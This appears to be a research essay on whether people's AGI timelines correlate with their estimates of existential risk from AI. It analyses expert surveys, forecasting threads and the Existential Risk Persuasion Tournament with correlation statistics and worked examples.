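Forethought's best counterargument is that superintelligence that comes soon will probably come from the current approach to AI, whereas a later one might come from something harder to align. Today's models learn from an enormous amount of human writing and pick up a detailed understanding of human values, which further training can build on. An AI trained from nothing to win strategy games would not start with that understanding. MacAskill and Taylor take this argument seriously, but still think it quite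 likely that the risk of takeover is lower on longer timelines.

### Whether the most useful time comes at the end

A more serious objection is that the number of years before AGI may be a poor measure of progress on safety. Safety researchers working decades before AGI have to guess what it will look like. Once it exists, they can study it directly and use it in their research. Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" at that point: weeks or months of very rapid progress, about a year of fairly fast progress, and then diminishing returns. In some of his scenarios, the best policy is therefore to reach AGI sooner than planned and then pause before deploying it fully.

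If Bostrom is right, a one-year pause with a finished AGI in 2030 could improve safety more than several extra years of waiting for it. A forecaster who believed this would care much more about whether developers pause than about when AGI arrives. She could accept that safety work takes time and still estimate almost the same risk of catastrophe if AGI arrives in 2030 as if it arrives in 2050.

The AI Futures Project's proposals try to use both kinds of time. *AI 2040* recommends that governments delay superintelligence until 2040, instead of letting it arrive in 2030 as it otherwise would in the scenario. *How to pace the US frontier* says that letting companies advance when there is a strong case that it's safe would give the world more time with capable AIs that can work on safety. This delay would come between capable AI and superintelligence, so it doesn't require AGI itself to come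 late.

But the two kinds of time probably aren't independent. Forethought expects takeoff to be slower on longer timelines, which would give people longer to use AIs of roughly human ability under control. Competition also makes a voluntary pause hard to rely on. In Gan's model of the race between labs, one lab slowing down alone achieves much less than a rule that binds all of them. If nobody pauses, there may be little time to use the windfall, and the research finished beforehand matters more. The objection gives forecasters a good reason to think that risk depends less on when advanced AI arrives, but they would need considerable confidence in a pause to think that it doesn't depend on timing at all.

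### Other dangers of a long wait

Long timelines also change who is likely to build AGI and what the world is like when they do. MacAskill and Taylor each estimated the chance of power becoming so concentrated over roughly the next century that fewer than 20 people control almost all of the world's resources. Both assumed that AI itself doesn't take over. Taylor's estimates were 24% if AI automates its own research by 2027, 20% if it does so by 2035 and 25% if it does so by 2045. MacAskill's were about 20%, 14% and 20%.

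Both curves dip in the middle because a sudden takeoff could help a small group seize power on the short timeline, while MacAskill and Taylor think China is more likely to lead on the long one. They consider extreme concentration of power more likely in China than in the United States. They also expect slightly more risk from war and biological weapons on longer timelines, though only a few percent on any timeline. They describe their numbers as guesses that might come out differently on another day.

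The effect on the correlation depends on what counts as an AI catastrophe. If a survey covers only AI taking control from humans, these estimates don't count against the argument. If it also covers coups that people carry out with AI, a forecaster could reasonably think that 2035 is safer than either 2027 or 2045. A straight-line measure such as r would then understate how closely her risk estimate depends on the date.

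### Should the correlation be strong?

In his 2022 comments, Kokotajlo wrote that timelines, takeoff speeds and p(doom) "really should be heavily correlated", and he was surprised that people's views weren't already more correlated. His reasons were largely the ones above: a short timeline leaves less time to prepare, and a fast takeoff leaves less time to react and correct mistakes.

Heninger suggested that a general sense of doom, rather than detailed reasoning, might drive people's answers to many separate questions about AI. Richard Korzekwa, who had also entered estimates in Lifland's thread, replied that one belief could reasonably connect several pessimistic views. If current research will lead to AGI by default, with little warning, then timelines are short, takeoff is fast, alignment is hard to get right on the first try, and governments will struggle to coordinate in time.

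But pessimists often hold other views that this belief doesn't explain. For example, Korzekwa said, they expect that no warning, however alarming, would lead anyone to behave better, and they are convinced that narrow AI makes no strategic difference. Someone could expect AGI next year and reject both views. Kokotajlo mostly agreed, saying that these views should be only mildly correlated with timelines and takeoff, and that measuring the actual correlations would help show how much bias people have.

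That test needs a prediction of how strong the correlation should be without any bias. Most participants in Lifland's thread gave no timeline, so the thread doesn't provide this prediction directly, but their curves allow a rough calculation.

A hypothetical early forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving in 2025–2030, 30% in 2030–2040, and 10% in each of the last two periods. A hypothetical late forecaster gives the same periods 5%, 20%, 25% and 50%. Their median years are 2030 and 2060. If both use the median participant's curve, the early forecaster's total risk is 63% and the late forecaster's is 44%, a difference of 19 points. This is smaller than the 40-point difference between the ends of the curve because both forecasters are unsure of the date.

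Now imagine a group in which half the people have the early timeline and half have the late one. Everyone accepts the same slope, but they disagree about the overall danger as much as the thread's participants did, for reasons unrelated to their timelines. The standard deviation of the participants' estimates for AGI in the 2030s, a measure of their typical distance from the average, was about 27 points. If D is the difference that timelines make, the correlation between arrival year and risk is:

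r = −(D/2) / √((D/2)² + 27²)

| Curve that everyone follows | Risk, early timeline | Risk, late timeline | Difference (D) | Predicted r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland | 56% | 49% | 7 points | −0.13 |
| Metaculus community | 37% | 20% | 17 points | −0.30 |
| Median participant | 63% | 44% | 19 points | −0.33 |
| Kokotajlo | 78% | 57% | 21 points | −0.35 |

Even with Kokotajlo's steep curve, timelines would account for only about an eighth of the variation in risk estimates. McAleese's straight line gives a correlation of −0.49, but only if half the group is certain that advanced AI will arrive in 2030 and the other half is certain of 2060.

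The predicted correlation depends heavily on how much people disagree for other reasons. If that disagreement had a standard deviation of 10 points instead of 27, the median participant's curve would give a correlation of −0.69. Most real groups aren't split into two camps thirty years apart, and a narrower range of timelines would weaken the correlation. A risk question with a near deadline would strengthen it, because of the arithmetic described earlier.

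For a question about conditional risk, in a group as divided as this one, the argument therefore predicts an r of roughly −0.1 to −0.35, so a weak correlation in a survey would be no reason to reject it. A correlation of −0.6 would be stronger than the argument can easily explain by itself, and would suggest that people who expect AGI soon also consider it more dangerous whatever its arrival date.

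## What surveys of experts show

In February 2026 the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small event that the Centre for Effective Altruism runs for leaders in the field of existential risk, asked attendees to estimate existential risk and the year by which AGI had a 50% chance of arriving. The correlation between the two was −0.25, meaning that attendees who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher estimates of risk. This appears to be the only survey of experts from 2025 or 2026 with a published figure for the correlation. The figure is within the range expected from the argument about lost time, but it is based on only 59 sets of answers, and a sample that small could produce it by chance.

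### Leaders in AI safety

The 59 respondents were the attendees who agreed to let the organizers publish their answers. For the timeline question, the organizers defined AGI as an AI system or collection of systems that can fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. The AI had to be able to do the jobs better and more cheaply than people, whether or not employers adopted it. For the risk question, respondents estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100.

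| | Median | Mean | Middle half of answers | Full range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year with a 50% chance of AGI | 2033 | 2034 | 2031–2036 | 2027–2045 |
| Year with a 25% chance of AGI (48 answers) | 2030 | 2030 | 2028–2031 | 2026–2040 |
| Risk before 2100 | 25% | 34% | 14–50% | 5–95% |

The respondents agreed much more about when AGI would arrive than about how dangerous it would be. Almost three-quarters gave at least a 50% chance of AGI by 2035. The risk estimates had a standard deviation of 24 percentage points, and nine respondents put the risk at 70% or more.

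With an r of −0.25, timelines and risk estimates shared about 6% of their variation. To see how much chance could have affected the result, we can convert r to a scale on which its uncertainty depends only on the number of people, n:

z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)], with a standard error of 1 / √(n − 3)

Here z is −0.255 and the standard error is 0.134, which gives a 95% interval of about −0.48 to +0.01 when converted back to correlations. If timelines and risk were unrelated, samples of this size would still show a correlation at least this strong, in one direction or the other, about one time in 18. Both results are calculated as if the attendees were a random sample of some larger group, which they were not, so the real uncertainty is greater.

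A weak correlation can still go with a noticeable difference in risk estimates. The middle half of the AGI dates covers five years, which suggests a standard deviation of about four years. The best-fit line would then fall by 0.25 × 24/4, or about 1.5 percentage points, for each year later that respondents expect AGI. Someone who expected AGI five years earlier than a colleague would, on average, put the risk seven or eight points higher.

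This is close to what the argument about lost time predicts for such a group. McAleese guessed that each year of alignment research reduces risk by one point. If everyone at the summit accepted that rate and otherwise disagreed for reasons unrelated to timelines, r would be about −0.17. The median participant in Lifland's thread put risk 14 points lower if AGI arrives in the 2030s rather than the late 2020s. That is a steeper decline over the relevant years, and would give an r of about −0.3. The survey result lies between these two values, but it doesn't confirm the argument, because a shared outlook could produce the same correlation.

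Arithmetic explains very little of the correlation. Every respondent gave AGI at least a 50% chance by 2045, so nearly all of them must have considered it very likely by 2100. If the person with the earliest date was certain of AGI by 2100, the person with the latest gave it 90%, and both put the conditional risk at 34%, their overall risks would be 34% and about 31%. In a group that disagreed this much about risk, a three-point difference between people whose dates were 18 years apart would produce a correlation of only about −0.03.

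The risk question covered every cause, including nuclear war and engineered pandemics as well as AI. Respondents' estimates of the non-AI risks may vary for reasons unrelated to when they expect AGI, so the correlation with AI risk alone could be somewhat stronger. Respondents also understood disempowerment in different ways. One did not count futures in which humans' considered preferences still had a major influence. Another put the chance of extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment significantly likely, and added that it might not be bad.

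Timelines made a clearer difference to what respondents wanted the field to work on. The organizers asked whether it should direct more or fewer resources to various problems, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). Work on the risk of people using AI to seize power got the most support, averaging +0.78. Work on takeover by misaligned AI averaged −0.14, but answers differed by timeline. Respondents who gave AGI a 50% chance by 2032 or earlier leaned toward more resources for it, while those with later dates leaned substantially toward fewer.

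This split is weak evidence about how dangerous each side thinks AGI is. Someone can consider misaligned AI the greatest danger and still think other problems are more neglected. A short timeline can also make a problem more urgent without making it more likely. One critic of the survey pointed out that some respondents may have voted for growth everywhere, while others may have assumed a fixed budget had to be divided among the problems.

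### Machine-learning researchers

AI Impacts, the research group behind the work of Grace and colleagues, has surveyed far more people, most of whom have no professional stake in AI safety. For its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), it emailed about 4,271 researchers who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine-learning conferences. It received 738 responses, some partial, for a response rate of 17%.

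Each respondent saw only a random selection of the questions, which kept the survey short but makes correlations between answers harder to study. According to Grace and colleagues, 461 people in the 2022 survey gave usable forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), 162 answered the question about extinction or disempowerment from human inability to control advanced AI, and far fewer answered both.

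AI Impacts released the anonymized answers, and Heninger used them for a quick test of his idea that a general sense of doom drives people's views. He picked three pairs of questions:

- the chance that technological progress becomes ten times faster within two years of HLMI, against the year with a 50% chance of HLMI
- the chance of AI vastly better than humans within two years of HLMI, against the chance of HLMI within 20 years
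- the chance of human extinction through loss of control over HLMI, against the chance of HLMI within ten years

None of the three pairs looked correlated to him. The first two compare timelines with the speed of takeoff, and only the last compares timelines with risk.

Heninger gave no correlation coefficients, and the last comparison probably included few people. If the survey software assigned the HLMI and extinction questions independently, about 100 people answered both. Only about half would have given a probability for HLMI within ten years, because the rest gave the years by which they expected HLMI to reach fixed probabilities. With 50 people, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.28 in either direction to be statistically significant, so Heninger could easily have missed one as strong as that among the safety leaders. The ten-year horizon made a correlation even harder to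 detect, because the pooled forecast in 2022 gave HLMI only a 10% chance by 2029, so many answers must have been close to zero.

Heninger thought the survey was probably a poor test of his idea, which was about AI safety researchers. He also didn't know how to interpret the result, since the respondents might have reasoned carefully about each question separately or had no model of the future at all. He suggested a proper survey of safety researchers with many more questions. The 2026 survey has the kind of respondents he wanted, but its published results include a correlation for only one pair of answers.

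No one appears to have published a proper analysis of the individual answers from the 2022 survey or the larger one in 2023. Grace and colleagues divide the 2023 answers by region, career and amount of prior thought, but don't compare each person's HLMI date with that person's risk estimate. In July 2025, Katja Grace wrote in a reply to AlexChalk's *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025) that the results of a 2024 survey should be out soon.

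The 2023 data, which AI Impacts also released, could support a much better test than any so far. In that survey, 2,704 people estimated the chance that HLMI's long-run effect would be "extremely bad". They couldn't skip this question, so nearly all of the 1,714 people with usable HLMI forecasts should have answered it. A sample of that size would give an estimate of r accurate to within about 0.05. Respondents also had to assume that HLMI will exist, which removes most of the arithmetic link between timelines and risk. An analyst would have to treat people who named years separately from people who gave probabilities, because the difference in wording alone moved the typical HLMI date by 17 years.

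The published breakdowns give only indirect evidence. Researchers who took their undergraduate degrees in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. They were also more worried about extinction, with a median risk estimate of 10%, compared with 5% for those who studied in North America or Europe. But when asked about the overall effect of HLMI, researchers from every region gave a median of 5% to "extremely bad" outcomes, and the Asian group gave a higher median to "extremely good" outcomes than the others did. The apparent link depends on which risk question we use, and the regions differ in many other ways that could explain it.

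### National security professionals

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 111 people from the US national security community between April and July 2026. Most had worked in government, typically for about ten years. The team sent 350 invitations to people found through professional networks and participants' suggestions.

The survey asked when "AGI-like" systems would emerge, meaning AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains. The median was 2032. Respondents also estimated several kinds of risk:

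| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| AI operates outside human control within ten years | Median 33%, with the middle half of answers from 15% to 75% |
| AI causes a catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050 | 26% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10% |
| AI causes human extinction within 50 years | More than half of respondents gave a probability below 1% |

The questionnaire covered both timelines and risk, but Tkeshelashvili and colleagues don't report how the two compare. They compare respondents' estimates of catastrophic risk only with the highest risk they would accept in return for the benefits of leading in AI. Of the 56 respondents who gave a definite answer to both questions, 61% put the actual risk at or above their own limit. The team shares only aggregated data, so outsiders can't calculate the correlation between timelines and risk.

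If the team does calculate the correlation, the result will depend on which risk question it uses. The question about losing control would produce a negative correlation partly because its deadline is only ten years away, and people who expect advanced AI after that would give a lower probability of losing control before it. The catastrophe question would be less affected.

Even without the correlation, the survey helps show that groups with nearly the same timelines can give very different answers about the worst outcomes. The national security professionals expected AGI at about the same time as the safety leaders, whose median was 2033. Yet most of the national security professionals put extinction from AI below 1%, while the safety leaders' median for extinction or disempowerment was 25%. Part of this gap comes from the questions, because the safety leaders' estimate also covered disempowerment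 and causes other than AI. The high estimates for loss of control suggest that many national security professionals expected AI to escape human control without causing extinction.

Other recent surveys had different aims. For example, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) examined why experts disagree about the risk.

### Noisy answers

Any estimate of how closely people's beliefs are related relies on their survey answers, which record those beliefs imperfectly. In their 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked researchers for dates directly, but also asked how much of the way to human-level performance their own area of AI had come since they started working in it. Extrapolating from those answers gave a median of 19 more years, compared with 24 years when researchers were asked directly about HLMI and 93 years when they were asked about the full automation of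 all occupations. If one person's date can change this much with the wording, a single question is a rough measure of that person's timeline.

Some answers are mistakes. In the 2023 survey, 196 people gave probabilities that fell as the deadline moved later, which is impossible because an event that happens by one deadline has also happened by any later one. Of the 111 national security professionals, 19 put their early, middle and late dates for AI progress in the wrong order. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues corrected two of these answers and kept only the middle date from the other 17.

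If the errors in the two answers are unrelated to each other and to people's real beliefs, they weaken the correlation by a predictable amount:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of timelines × reliability of risk estimates)

Reliability is the share of the variation in answers that comes from real differences in belief. Several safety leaders commented that physical work pushed their AGI dates back, one of them by one to three years. Others may not have thought about robots. Suppose differences like this had a standard deviation of two years, and the timelines as a whole had a standard deviation of four. The reliability of the timelines would then be 1 − 2²/4² = 0.75. If the risk estimates had a standard deviation of 24 points, and random error accounted for ten, their reliability would be 0.83. The true correlation would then be −0.25 / √(0.75 × 0.83), or about −0.32.

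This correction assumes that the errors are unrelated, but sometimes they won't be. A respondent who pictures a very powerful system when reading "AGI" may give both a later date and a higher risk. That would shift r in the positive direction and make a negative correlation look weaker than it is.

In the 2022 survey, a quarter of respondents gave "extremely bad" outcomes a probability of 0%. Someone who sees no danger will answer 0% whether they expect HLMI in ten years or a hundred, so their timelines can't affect their risk estimates.

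### A narrow range of timelines

Correlations are usually weaker in groups whose members are alike. Height helps a great deal in basketball, but it is a much weaker guide to who is best among professional players, because nearly all of them are tall. The safety leaders' AGI dates spanned only 18 years, and half of them fell between 2031 and 2036. One commenter estimated from the charts from the 2023 researcher survey that the middle half of dates for full automation ran from about 2045 to beyond 2120.

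There is a standard formula for estimating what r would be in a group whose timelines were k times as spread out, if the same straight line and the same scatter around it applied:

r in the wider group = kr / √(1 + r²(k² − 1))

A correlation of −0.25 becomes −0.46 if timelines are twice as spread out. The estimated change in risk for each extra year is no larger, but the wider variation in timelines accounts for more of the differences between people's risk estimates.

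At 1.5 points a year, the safety leaders' line would fall from 34% in 2034 to zero by about 2057, so the same slope can't hold in a group where many people expect AGI in the 2060s or later. We also can't tell from the safety leaders' answers whether it holds even to 2050, because none of them gave a date later than 2045.

### Recruiting people who are already worried

Critics of the 2026 survey objected mainly to the choice of respondents. One thought the organizers had invited people partly because they agreed with a particular set of ideas, which he guessed represented about 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. The attendees then had memos to read, including some in favor of more work on AI-enabled human takeover, and that work ranked highest in the survey. He worried that the organizers were presenting the views of an echo chamber as those of the field's leaders.

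Another critic named five groups outside this circle, including the Pause AI movement, academic machine-learning researchers and people close to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about AI for decades. An attendee replied that about half of the five were decently represented. The critic was more concerned about whether the strongest opponents of the consensus were there, and about averaging the views of the field's main thinkers with those of everyone else at the event.

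The organizers accepted that an event about existential risk selects for people with certain views. They thought the memos had less influence than the first critic suggested, because many attendees had probably answered the survey before reading the memos. Soon after launch, they had also let attendees' votes decide which memos were most prominent, and memos on the risks of AI that does what its developers want were popular. They said the respondents still held a wide range of views.

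The memos are a serious problem for the question about resources, but they are less likely to have changed anyone's AGI date or overall risk estimate. Who didn't attend matters more for the correlation. A third critic pointed out that the field selects for short timelines as well as for concern. People who worry about present-day AI but don't expect AGI soon often call themselves AI ethicists and are unlikely to attend a summit on existential security.

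Ten invented forecasters show what this can do to r. The table gives each one's AGI date and risk estimate.

| Forecasters with a risk of 20% or more | Forecasters with a risk of 10% or less |
|---|---|
| 2030, 40% | 2035, 5% |
| 2030, 20% | 2045, 5% |
| 2035, 30% | 2050, 10% |
| 2040, 20% | 2060, 5% |
| 2045, 30% | 2070, 5% |
| **r = −0.18** | **r = −0.08** |

Across all ten forecasters, the correlation (r) is −0.61. It is only −0.18 among the worried forecasters in the left column, and weaker still among the skeptics. Most of the overall correlation comes from the difference between the two groups, so someone who surveyed only one group would miss it and might conclude that timelines hardly matter.

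People with long timelines may also need a stronger reason to join the field. Someone who expects AGI in 2030 might take up safety work with a risk estimate of 10%, while someone who expects it in 2045 might do so only at 40%. Among those who join, longer timelines would then tend to go with higher risk estimates, which would hide some of the negative correlation in the wider population.

Low response rates cause a milder form of the same problem. They distort r only if people's willingness to answer depends on their views. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that some AI researchers suspected the 2023 survey was biased toward alarm, and that AI Impacts had received money from organizations that promote effective altruism.

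AI Impacts tried to avoid drawing mainly people who were worried about AI. Its invitations described the topic only as the future of AI progress and offered $50 for taking part. Grace and colleagues compared samples of people who did and did not respond, and found that researchers in industry took part at a little over 60% of the overall rate and those with at least 1,000 citations at just under 70%. But only about 10% of participants had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, so people with strong prior concerns about AI can't have made up most of the sample.

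A commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* estimated that if worried researchers had been three times as likely to respond as the others, the true share who gave an extreme outcome at least a 10% chance would be about 20%, rather than the survey's 40%. The commenter thought a threefold difference was implausibly large for a survey presented as being about AI progress.

Even a bias that large might hardly affect the correlation. If each worried forecaster in the table is three times as likely to answer as each unworried one, the expected average risk rises from 17% to 22.5%, but r moves only from −0.61 to −0.60. Enough unworried people still answer to show the difference between the two columns. Response bias is therefore a bigger problem for the AI Impacts estimates of how much risk researchers see than it would be for a correlation calculated from the same data. The safety leaders' survey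 has the opposite weakness, because it left out nearly everyone who belonged in the right-hand column.

Combining different groups has the reverse effect. The correlation is close to zero within each column of the table, but −0.61 when the columns are pooled. That figure is correct for the ten people as a whole, but it mostly reflects whatever makes one group more worried than the other, which could be their timelines or any other difference between them.

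## What the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament shows

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters expected AGI later than AI experts did and thought AI much less likely to cause human extinction. This comparison of two groups doesn't show that individuals with shorter timelines expect more risk. The tournament's closing survey suggests that timelines explain only a small part of the gap between the groups' risk estimates.

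### How the tournament worked

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022. According to Bridget Williams, who wrote up some of the results with the institute, the 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Thirty-two of the experts specialized in AI, and the others worked on biological, nuclear or climate risks, or on existential risk in general.

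The tournament had four stages and 59 questions. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that participants first made forecasts alone, then joined online groups of either superforecasters or experts. Each group of superforecasters later merged with a group of experts, and the combined teams debated the questions again. Teams wrote up the best case for their median forecast and the arguments for higher and lower ones. Participants could revise their forecasts until October 31.

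Forecasting tournaments normally reward accuracy, which is difficult to do when the question is about extinction by 2100. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) argues that ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to such questions because feedback is slow and few short-run events are good proxies for long-run outcomes. The organizers of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament therefore promised prizes for accuracy only on questions about 2024 and 2030.

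For forecasts about later years, the tournament used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what other superforecasters and experts would say, and more accurate predictions of those answers scored higher. If the median superforecaster says 0.4% and the median expert says 3%, someone who predicted 0.5% and 4% scores better than someone who predicted 5% and 10%, whatever either of them believes. The hope is that predicting what careful people will conclude makes participants more careful about their own forecasts.

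The tournament also gave persuasion prizes for written explanations that helped other people forecast more accurately. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger and colleagues, 2023), the tournament's main report, still found large disagreements and very little convergence between the two sides.

### The two groups' forecasts

Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians for the end of the tournament:

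| | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2030 | 1% | 9% |
| AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 46% |
| AGI by 2100 | 74.8% | 87% |
| Year with a 50% chance of "advanced AI" | 2060 | 2046 |
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI causes extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| AI causes extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

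The AGI question was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by each date that AGI exists. The test for "advanced AI" was more concrete. A single system had to pass as human in a two-hour conversation with a judge trying to expose it, answer questions in many fields, solve job-interview programming problems, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* in about 100 hours of play. Extinction again meant a human population below 5,000.

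The experts expected AGI sooner and gave higher risks at every date, but the two gaps are very different in size. If we assume that only AGI could cause extinction, dividing the ratio between the groups' extinction estimates by the ratio between their AGI estimates gives roughly how much more dangerous the experts thought AGI would be before the deadline.

| Deadline | Experts' extinction estimate as a multiple of superforecasters' | Experts' AGI estimate as a multiple of superforecasters' | Ratio that remains |
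|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 200 | 9 | 22 |
| 2050 | 37 | 2.2 | 16 |
| 2100 | 7.9 | 1.2 | 6.8 |

Timelines matter most to risk estimates for the nearest deadline, because AGI that arrives after a deadline can't cause a catastrophe before it. Both the experts and the superforecasters thought AGI would probably exist by 2100, yet the experts still put the risk of extinction from AI by then about eight times as high.

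The experts' AGI figures are fragile because, according to Hadshar, only five AI experts answered that question. Twenty-nine estimated the risk of extinction, so the two medians come mostly from different people. Including the tournament's other experts lowers the median probability of AGI by 2030 from 9% to 3%, but barely changes the medians for 2050 and 2100.

Scott Alexander's review, *The Extinction Tournament*, points out that superforecasters and experts gave similar answers on questions with clear past data, such as climate change or how often the World Health Organization declares an emergency. They disagreed about things that had never happened, including AI catastrophes, global nuclear war and engineered pandemics.

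### Why the medians can't show a correlation among individuals

If two groups differ in both median timeline and median risk, the correlation between those medians is exactly −1 or +1, because a straight line always fits two points. The individuals in those groups can show the opposite pattern, as these six invented forecasters do.

| Group | Year with a 50% chance of AGI | Risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|
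| Expert | 2035 | 1% |
| Expert | 2045 | 3% |
| Expert | 2055 | 8% |
| Superforecaster | 2050 | 0% |
| Superforecaster | 2060 | 1% |
| Superforecaster | 2070 | 11% |

The median expert expects AGI in 2045 and puts the risk at 3%, while the median superforecaster expects it in 2060 and puts the risk at 1%. As in the real tournament, the group with the shorter timeline is more worried. But within each group, the people with the longest timelines are the most worried. Across all six people, later timelines go with higher risk estimates (a correlation of +0.66), which is the opposite of the pattern in the medians.

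Nothing suggests that the real participants followed this reversed pattern, but the published medians can't rule it out. The institute's summaries of the tournament don't give a correlation between individuals' AGI and extinction forecasts, but outside researchers could calculate one from the raw data the institute has released.

The result would be imprecise. At most 47 participants answered the AGI question, and in a sample that size a correlation must be stronger than about 0.29 to be statistically significant. The question about advanced AI had up to 58 answers, about as many as the survey of safety leaders. Superforecasters' estimates of extinction also ranged from zero to more than 10%, with many far below 0.1%, so a few high answers would largely determine r. It would be better to rank the answers and correlate the ranks.

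The teams' written explanations give some evidence about individuals. One of the two central arguments Hadshar lists about AI catastrophe was whether sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time to cause it. One team reported that its optimists were less certain than its pessimists that AI would develop quickly, and questioned whether it would reach AGI at all. In that team, at least, longer timelines went with lower risk estimates. The other argument was about how AI could kill nearly everyone, including millions of people in remote places. A forecaster can find that implausible regardless of when they expect AGI.

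*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a finding about individuals. Participants who were most convinced of the risk from AI gave especially extreme long-range forecasts, but their short-range forecasts were not unusual. If they were worried because they expected rapid progress, we might expect their short-range forecasts to be unusual too. Karger and colleagues suggest instead that people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when nobody will soon be able to check their forecasts.

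This is only weak evidence against a link between timelines and expected risk. Someone who expects AGI in 2040 could easily agree with someone who expects it in 2060 about what AI will be able to do in 2024, and many of the short-range questions had nothing to do with AI.

### How much of the gap timelines could explain

After the tournament, the institute surveyed participants again, this time asking them to estimate the risk of extinction if AGI arrives by 2070. It defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labor, or AI that transforms the world to a similar degree. The respondents included 78 superforecasters and 23 AI experts.

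| Median answer | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2070 | 13% | 20% |
| AI causes extinction by 2100 (the same people's tournament forecasts) | 0.225% | 2% |
| Extinction by 2100, given AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction by 2200, given AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

A superforecaster with these median views who became certain of AGI by 2070 would raise her estimate of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%. That is still only half the estimate from the AI experts who took the survey (2%) and a third of the estimate from all the AI experts in the tournament (3%).

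Certainty is also a much bigger change than adopting the experts' timeline, since the experts themselves gave AGI by 2070 only a 20% chance. To see what their timeline would do, we can split the superforecaster's estimate into worlds with AGI by 2070 and worlds without it:

0.225% = 0.13 × 1% + 0.87 × 0.11%

The 0.11% is the extinction risk she must assign if AGI does not arrive by 2070 for her estimates to match her total. If she raises the chance of AGI from 13% to 20% and changes nothing else, the total becomes 0.20 × 1% + 0.80 × 0.11%, or about 0.29%, which is less than a tenth of a percentage point closer to the experts' 2%.

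The same calculation for the median expert is 2% = 0.20 × 6% + 0.80 × 1%. Replacing the expert's 20% chance of AGI with the superforecasters' 13% lowers the result to 1.65%. The difference in timelines therefore accounts for between 4% and 20% of the 1.8-point gap, depending on whose estimates of the danger we use. Most of the rest comes from disagreement about how likely extinction is if AGI arrives and if it doesn't.

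The result is similar for the survey's other measure of progress, "transformative AI", defined as an annual rise of more than 15% in the world economy. The groups' timelines differed more on this measure, with superforecasters giving it a 3.8% chance by 2070 and AI experts 15%. But a superforecaster who adopted the experts' 15% would still put the risk of extinction by 2100 at only about 0.32%.

The conditional question has a serious problem, which is that it asked about human extinction without saying that AI had to cause it. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, said the tournament's median forecast for extinction from any cause by 2100 was 1% among superforecasters and 6% among experts. These figures are the same as the survey's answers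 given AGI by 2070. Taken literally, this would mean that the arrival of AGI made no difference to the total risk of extinction.

Part of the rise from 0.225% to 1% may therefore come from counting nuclear war, pandemics and other causes. If so, a superforecaster who was certain of AGI would put the risk from AI alone below 1%, even further from the experts' 3%. The question's wording weakens the evidence that superforecasters' risk estimates depend on whether AGI arrives, but not the conclusion that differences in timelines alone can't explain the gap between the two groups.

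The superforecasters' survey timelines are also hard to reconcile with their tournament forecasts. They gave AGI a 13% chance by 2070 in the survey but a 20.5% chance by 2050 in the tournament. The two used different definitions of AGI, far more superforecasters answered the survey, and the survey did not reward accuracy. We can avoid relying on the 13% by using the tournament's figures for 2100. Dividing the superforecasters' 0.38% risk of extinction by their 74.8% chance of AGI gives a risk of about 0.5% if AGI were certain, again well below 3%.

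These calculations all treat the median answers as if they came from one person, which can be misleading. They also can't show whether AGI would be more dangerous in 2030 than in 2069, because the survey grouped together all dates up to 2070. A superforecaster who became convinced that AGI would arrive in 2030 might put the risk of extinction by 2100 above 1%, both because she thought early AGI more dangerous and because there would be more time for extinction to happen. The extra time could matter a good deal, since the superforecasters' median tripled when the deadline moved to 2200, though the experts' rose only from 6% to 7%.

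### What the accuracy study says about timelines

Four of the 38 tournament questions that had resolved by mid-2025 are about AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the two groups' forecasts for them. Three are about scores on standard tests of language models: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions across many subjects) and QuALITY (reading long passages). The fourth is about gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI achieved in July 2025.

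| Outcome | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, but the experts gave the actual outcomes about two and a half times the probability that the superforecasters did. This is a reason to trust the experts' timelines more, but a much weaker reason to trust their extinction forecasts, because someone can correctly predict that AI will soon win a gold medal in mathematics and still be wrong about whether it will cause human extinction.

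The institute also compared each participant's overall short-run accuracy with their estimates of long-run risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate participants were not consistently more or less worried than the rest.

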